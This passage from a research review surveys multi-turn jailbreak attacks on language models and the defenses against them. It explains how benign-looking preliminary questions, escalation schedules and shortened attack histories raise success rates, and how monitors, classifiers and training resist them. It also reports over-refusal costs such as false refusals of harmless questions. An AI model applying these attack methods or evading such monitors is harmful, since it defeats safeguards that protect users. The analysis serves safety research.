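|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing malice | 96% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Mild throughout | 96% | 100% | 90% | 66% | 96% | 46% | 48% |
| Random order | 24% | 28% | 100% | 60% | 94% | 48% | 66% |

The increasing order only tied for first on three of the models, although Li and colleagues write that it was strongest on all of them. On Mistral, a random order did just as well. On both Vicuna models, mild questions throughout did just as well, but a random order did very badly. The increasing order led by two or three requests out of 50 on Qwen2, and it had a large lead over both alternatives only on Llama-3.

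A second experiment by Li and colleagues complicates this result. It compared seven schedules that reached the same final level of malice in four steps without lowering it at any step. Success rates on Llama-3 ranged from 20% to 96%, so either the exact pattern of escalation matters a great deal or the results vary widely from run to run. There is some reason to suspect run-to-run variation. One schedule rose by one level at each step, which seems almost the same as the increasing order in the first experiment, yet it scored 68% instead of 82% on Llama-3 and 96% instead of 74% on ChatGLM.

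These results are evidence that context matters, since on several models the final success rate depended heavily on the earlier turns. They are weaker evidence that the questions must escalate. They also apply only loosely to the Contextual Interaction Attack, whose preliminary questions are meant to be harmless and are tailored to each request.

### What happens inside the model

Cheng and colleagues thought the model treats the earlier conversation as safe and so doesn't refuse the last question. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

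A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Husieva and Alvarez took the vector h at the end of the user's message, averaged it over harmful conversations and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

The projection of a new vector onto v is its harmfulness score. They evaluated this score by the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a useless score. They built the directions from 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals and tested them on 50 other goals of each kind, using Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

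The harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the attacks went on. They were generally easiest to tell apart when the model received the whole conversation, rather than only the latest message or the same conversation pasted into one message. The direction for harmfulness had little in common with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

This supports the claim that context matters, but it weakens Cheng and colleagues' explanation of how. If the model treated the conversation as safe, its activations should not show a growing signal of harm. It seems more likely that the model detects the harm in some form and answers anyway. The simplest objection is that later messages are more explicit and therefore easier to classify. The evidence is also correlational. Researchers can read a signal from a model's activations even if the model does not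 use it, and Husieva and Alvarez did not alter the signal to see whether the replies changed.

An earlier study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, points the other way. It examined Crescendo on Llama-3-8B. As Husieva and Alvarez summarize it, the model's representation of its own final reply moved toward the region for harmless text as the turns accumulated. Conversations compressed into one message produced similar representations, which suggests that their content mattered more than their division into turns. This study measured the model's reply and the other measured the user's message, so both could be right. But the earlier result comes from five handmade attacks on one model.

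### How much of the conversation is necessary

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, published the most direct test in October 2026. They took attacks that had already succeeded, removed messages from the beginning, and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation, where it wrote new replies. If the full attack reached a score v, and its last k messages alone reach a score vₖ, the "effective horizon" is the smallest k for which

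vₖ ≥ v − ε

where ε is a small allowance. Dividing k by the original number of messages gives the share of the attack that was still necessary.

For two-message X-Teaming attacks against Llama-3.3-70B, the average share was 0.73. A single attack of that length can only have a share of 0.5 or 1, so about 54% of them worked with the last message alone. TROJail, which trains its question writer by reinforcement learning, averaged 0.68 against Llama-3.1-8B, which implies about 64%. Longer attacks averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger test, 111 successful five-message X-Teaming attacks averaged 0.51.

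So some "multi-turn" successes are really single-message jailbreaks with an unnecessary introduction, which weakens the broad claim that these attacks work because of accumulated context. But this is fairly consistent with the Contextual Interaction Attack, because half of a five-message attack is two or three messages, about the length Cheng and colleagues used from the start. In their ablation, the first preliminary question also made far more difference than any later one.

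Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may have been needed to find the later ones, because the attacker chose each message after reading the previous replies. Their measure may also be biased toward short attacks. Each shortened version gets its own attempt and the target's replies vary, so one lucky success at a short length determines the result. They suggest repeating the replays for a more reliable estimate.

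Unnecessary history can make an attack less effective. Wei and colleagues extended failed five-turn X-Teaming attacks by five turns. Continuing the full conversation raised the overall success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six models. Going back to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5, and keeping only the messages necessary to reach that score raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the test, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.9% with the shortened history and to 22.0% with the full one. However, finding the shortened history takes extra queries, so part of that gain may again come from having more attempts.

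## Defenses: those the paper tested in 2024 and those built since

For the October 2024 revision, Cheng and colleagues ran the attack against five defenses, using the 50 AdvBench requests and two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2-7b. Most were designed to stop single-message attacks such as GCG, and three of the five made almost no difference. Newer defenses take more account of the conversation, and some do much better in their developers' own tests.

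### The five defenses in the paper

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model considers improbable. For a message of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent English has a low perplexity, while a GCG suffix has a very high one because its tokens rarely follow from each other. The windowed version scores each chunk of the message separately, so a long stretch of normal text can't hide a short stretch of nonsense by lowering the average. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 5.06, which is probably the logarithm of perplexity, since ordinary questions often have a perplexity well above 5.

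Neither version of the filter changed the attack's success rate. The filter measures fluency, and the attack's preliminary questions are in ordinary English, so they have low perplexity and pass.

The paraphrasing defense had GPT-4 reword each prompt before the target model received it. Rewording breaks a suffix that depends on exact tokens, but it preserves the meaning of a question. The attack lost one success out of 50 on each model.

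SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's replies. Cheng and colleagues used seven copies and a strong setting that, according to SmoothLLM's developers, cuts GCG's success rate to below 1%. Against the Contextual Interaction Attack, it prevented ten successes on Vicuna and five on Llama-2. Cheng and colleagues think this was mostly because the changes garbled the questions, so that the model asked the user to clarify. If so, the defense would probably garble harmless questions too.

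The self-reminder surrounds the user's message with instructions to answer responsibly. It worked best of the five defenses and halved the attack's success rate on Llama-2.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | 90% | 52% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 90% | 52% |
| Paraphrasing | 88% | 50% |
| SmoothLLM | 70% | 42% |
| Self-reminder | 66% | 26% |

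Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM also do little against newer multi-turn attacks. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both defenses on GPT-4o against five attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. The attacks' average success rate was 58.3% with no defense, 54.6% with paraphrasing and 55.2% with SmoothLLM.

Cheng and colleagues tested no defense that judges the whole conversation or checks the model's replies for harmful content. They also didn't measure how often each defense makes a model refuse harmless requests. That measurement matters most for the self-reminder, because a model that becomes more reluctant to answer anything will also answer fewer harmful requests.

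### Human attackers

Some defenses change the model itself, and these did much better against automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, August 2024) tested four of them, all versions of Llama-3-8B. RR and Cygnet alter the model's internal activations to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to resist disturbances to those activations, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

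Experienced red teamers held conversations with each model and tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard test set. Up to three people worked on each behavior, and each person had 30 minutes. The table compares their success rates with those of six automated single-turn attacks. The automated results for Cygnet come from its developers.

| Defense | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
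|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarize this as a success rate above 70% against defenses with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. That summary is accurate for LAT and Cygnet. However, human attackers succeeded only about 52% of the time against RR, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks in this test.

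The comparison can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns. About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one turn, but nobody tested the same people with a limit of one message. Ha and colleagues later compressed these 537 conversations into single prompts with similar success, so the red teamers' skill may have mattered as much as the number of turns. One tactic that worked against all four defenses was a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request, much like the Contextual Interaction Attack. The models had no additional filters, so the results don't show how a complete product would have done.

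### Training on multi-turn attacks

Developers often do refusal training on conversations with a single request, so one defense is to train on longer attacks as well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, had an attacking model and a target model talk for up to five turns, then trained both on the results and repeated the process three times.

Their method rewards a reply for where it leads. At some point in a conversation s, the target produces two possible replies, r and r′. The conversation continues from each one to its end, and a reward model scores the two endings, R and R′, for safety and helpfulness. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities from π_old to π_new to minimize

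[(1/η) × (ln(π_new(r | s) / π_old(r | s)) − ln(π_new(r′ | s) / π_old(r′ | s))) − (R − R′)]²

The constant η controls how far the model can move from its previous version. The model learns to favor r over r′ if r leads to a better ending, even when both replies look harmless at that point, as answers to preliminary questions often do.

After three rounds, the success rate of Guo and colleagues' own attacking model fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B. Attacks from outside the training process are a harder test, and their success rates on Zephyr also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen, another multi-turn attack. General ability hardly changed. The method used about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

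The evidence on wrongly refused requests is inconsistent. Guo and colleagues write that refusals of harmless prompts rose by 5.62%, but their results table shows an improvement on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Training a model to resist one attack may not protect it against another. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, a set of conversations from the team behind ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% on the standard model to 21.4% on the trained one, but the success rate of their own attack, X-Teaming, rose slightly, from 85.5% to 91.8%.

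Rahman and colleagues then used X-Teaming to build their own training set, XGuard-Train, which has 30,000 conversations with refusals in place of the harmful replies. The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B trained on general instruction data, either alone or combined with one of the two safety sets. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training data | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success | Math accuracy |
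|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% |
| With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% |
| With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% |

Each safety set worked best against the attack related to it. XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's success rate but had little effect on ActorAttack, and SafeMTData did the reverse. Both sets lowered the math score, but by no more than two points on Llama-3.1-8B. Rahman and colleagues' attack results for that second model are harder to use because the text and the table give different figures. X-Teaming's success rate after training on XGuard-Train is 22.6% in one and 52.2% in the other, though in both it is roughly half the rate after training on SafeMTData.

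### Monitoring the conversation

A monitor can leave the model unchanged and check the conversation as it develops. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use language-model prompts to make three judgments. One rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk, one decides whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and one decides whether the last reply could help someone do harm. The risk score for a turn is

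F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

Here R is the rating of the current message. The terms h and r are the verdicts on the history and the last reply, and α and β are their weights. Each term equals a fixed number if its verdict is bad and zero otherwise. The factor in front of the square root is 1 when R is 1 and zero when R is 5. History therefore counts most when the latest message looks harmless, a situation preliminary questions are meant to create. The score also gets a penalty if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns and its trend is upward.

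The system answers normally when the score is 2 or lower, answers more cautiously when it is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses when it is higher. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in that conversation.

On HarmBench requests, THRD reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. Without the check on the conversation history, the rate on Llama-3 was 26.1%, so checking it clearly helped. The order of the turns may matter less. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history in a test with another attack, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. These differences are too small to establish much, though Ma and colleagues take them as confirmation that order matters.

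The monitor stopped 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first turn, and nearly all the rest by the third. This early detection is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that a few messages often account for most of a longer attack's effect.

THRD adds 15 to 22 seconds to each turn on a single consumer graphics card, which would be a serious drawback in a chatbot. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless XSTest questions by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. XSTest uses single questions, so it doesn't measure the potentially greater harm of one false alarm ending an entire conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use and warn that attacks designed specifically for THRD could do better than those they tested.

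Other monitors that follow the conversation have been less successful. Gong and colleagues tested two, NBF and TCA, on GPT-4o against their five attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.3% to 50.2% with NBF and 54.2% with TCA. Three guard models that classify individual messages or replies lowered it further, to between 40.4% and 48.1%, so access to the history is evidently not enough to make a monitor effective. The comparison did not include THRD, whose much better results still come only from its developers' tests of two small models.

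Anthropic uses classifiers in its products. Its constitutional classifiers are separate models trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. A version from January 2026 judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, those two Claude models share the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers added. In the models' 2026 system card, which describes their abilities and safety, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

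The classifiers also affect people with no harmful purpose. An earlier commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that around 5% of a user's normal queries go to the less capable Opus model instead, and notes that the vast majority of requests are not malicious. That estimate is rough and applies to the previous version, but even a small error rate affects many people.

### Rewriting the replies

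Many adaptive attacks use a judge to score each reply, then choose the next message according to the score. D-Judge, a defense developed by Gong and colleagues, distorts those scores by having a small language model rewrite every reply before it reaches the user. The rewrite is meant to keep the reply's meaning, but it is worded so that an automatic judge scores it as more harmful than it is. The inflated score may lead the attacker to stop too early or pursue the wrong line of questions. A second model rejects the rewrite unless it and the original imply each other.

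D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues counted successes from the target's original replies, so the altered wording could not distort the final result. X-Teaming was the hardest attack to stop, though its success rate fell from 73.0% to 17.0%. Part of the effect came from attacks that ended early after a falsely high score. When X-Teaming continued regardless, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. The effect also depended on the attacker's judge. In another test of X-Teaming, D-Judge lowered the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the judge was GPT-4o, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it was the newer GPT-5.4.

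The rewriting has drawbacks for all users, because the system cannot identify attackers in advance. The base model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. An automatic judge also assigns this score, so D-Judge may have distorted it as well. Accuracy at following precise instructions barely changed. The system also has to generate each reply at least twice, and more if the first rewrite fails the check.

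Gong and colleagues say that D-Judge is unlikely to work against prompts prepared without feedback from the defended model. The Contextual Interaction Attack probably falls into this group because its questions are written in advance, but they did not test D-Judge against it.

### Recent models

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) tested whether sustained pressure wears down newer models. An attacking model tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to help with five harmful goals, including writing a phishing email and a fake academic abstract. Each of the 15 conversations could last up to ten rounds, and a panel of the same three models judged the replies.

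Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second, after the attacker presented the request differently. In the other 11, the models' replies varied at first but settled into refusal by the later rounds. There was no sign that the models' resistance gradually weakened.

This is very limited evidence that newer models resist multi-turn attacks. With 15 conversations, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacking model on single-turn examples, and in earlier tests it tended to stop pursuing its goal and become friendly in long conversations. Unlike the Contextual Interaction Attack, the attacking model also pursued the harmful goal from the start, so the target's early refusals became part of the context and may have made further refusals more likely.

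Anthropic's own tests include multi-turn conversations, but its summaries mostly compare one Claude model with another. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on updated multi-turn tests. Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation, which could help against preliminary questions.

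Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Progress against one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee progress against the other. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the results, much as the self-reminder had for Vicuna and Llama-2 in 2024.
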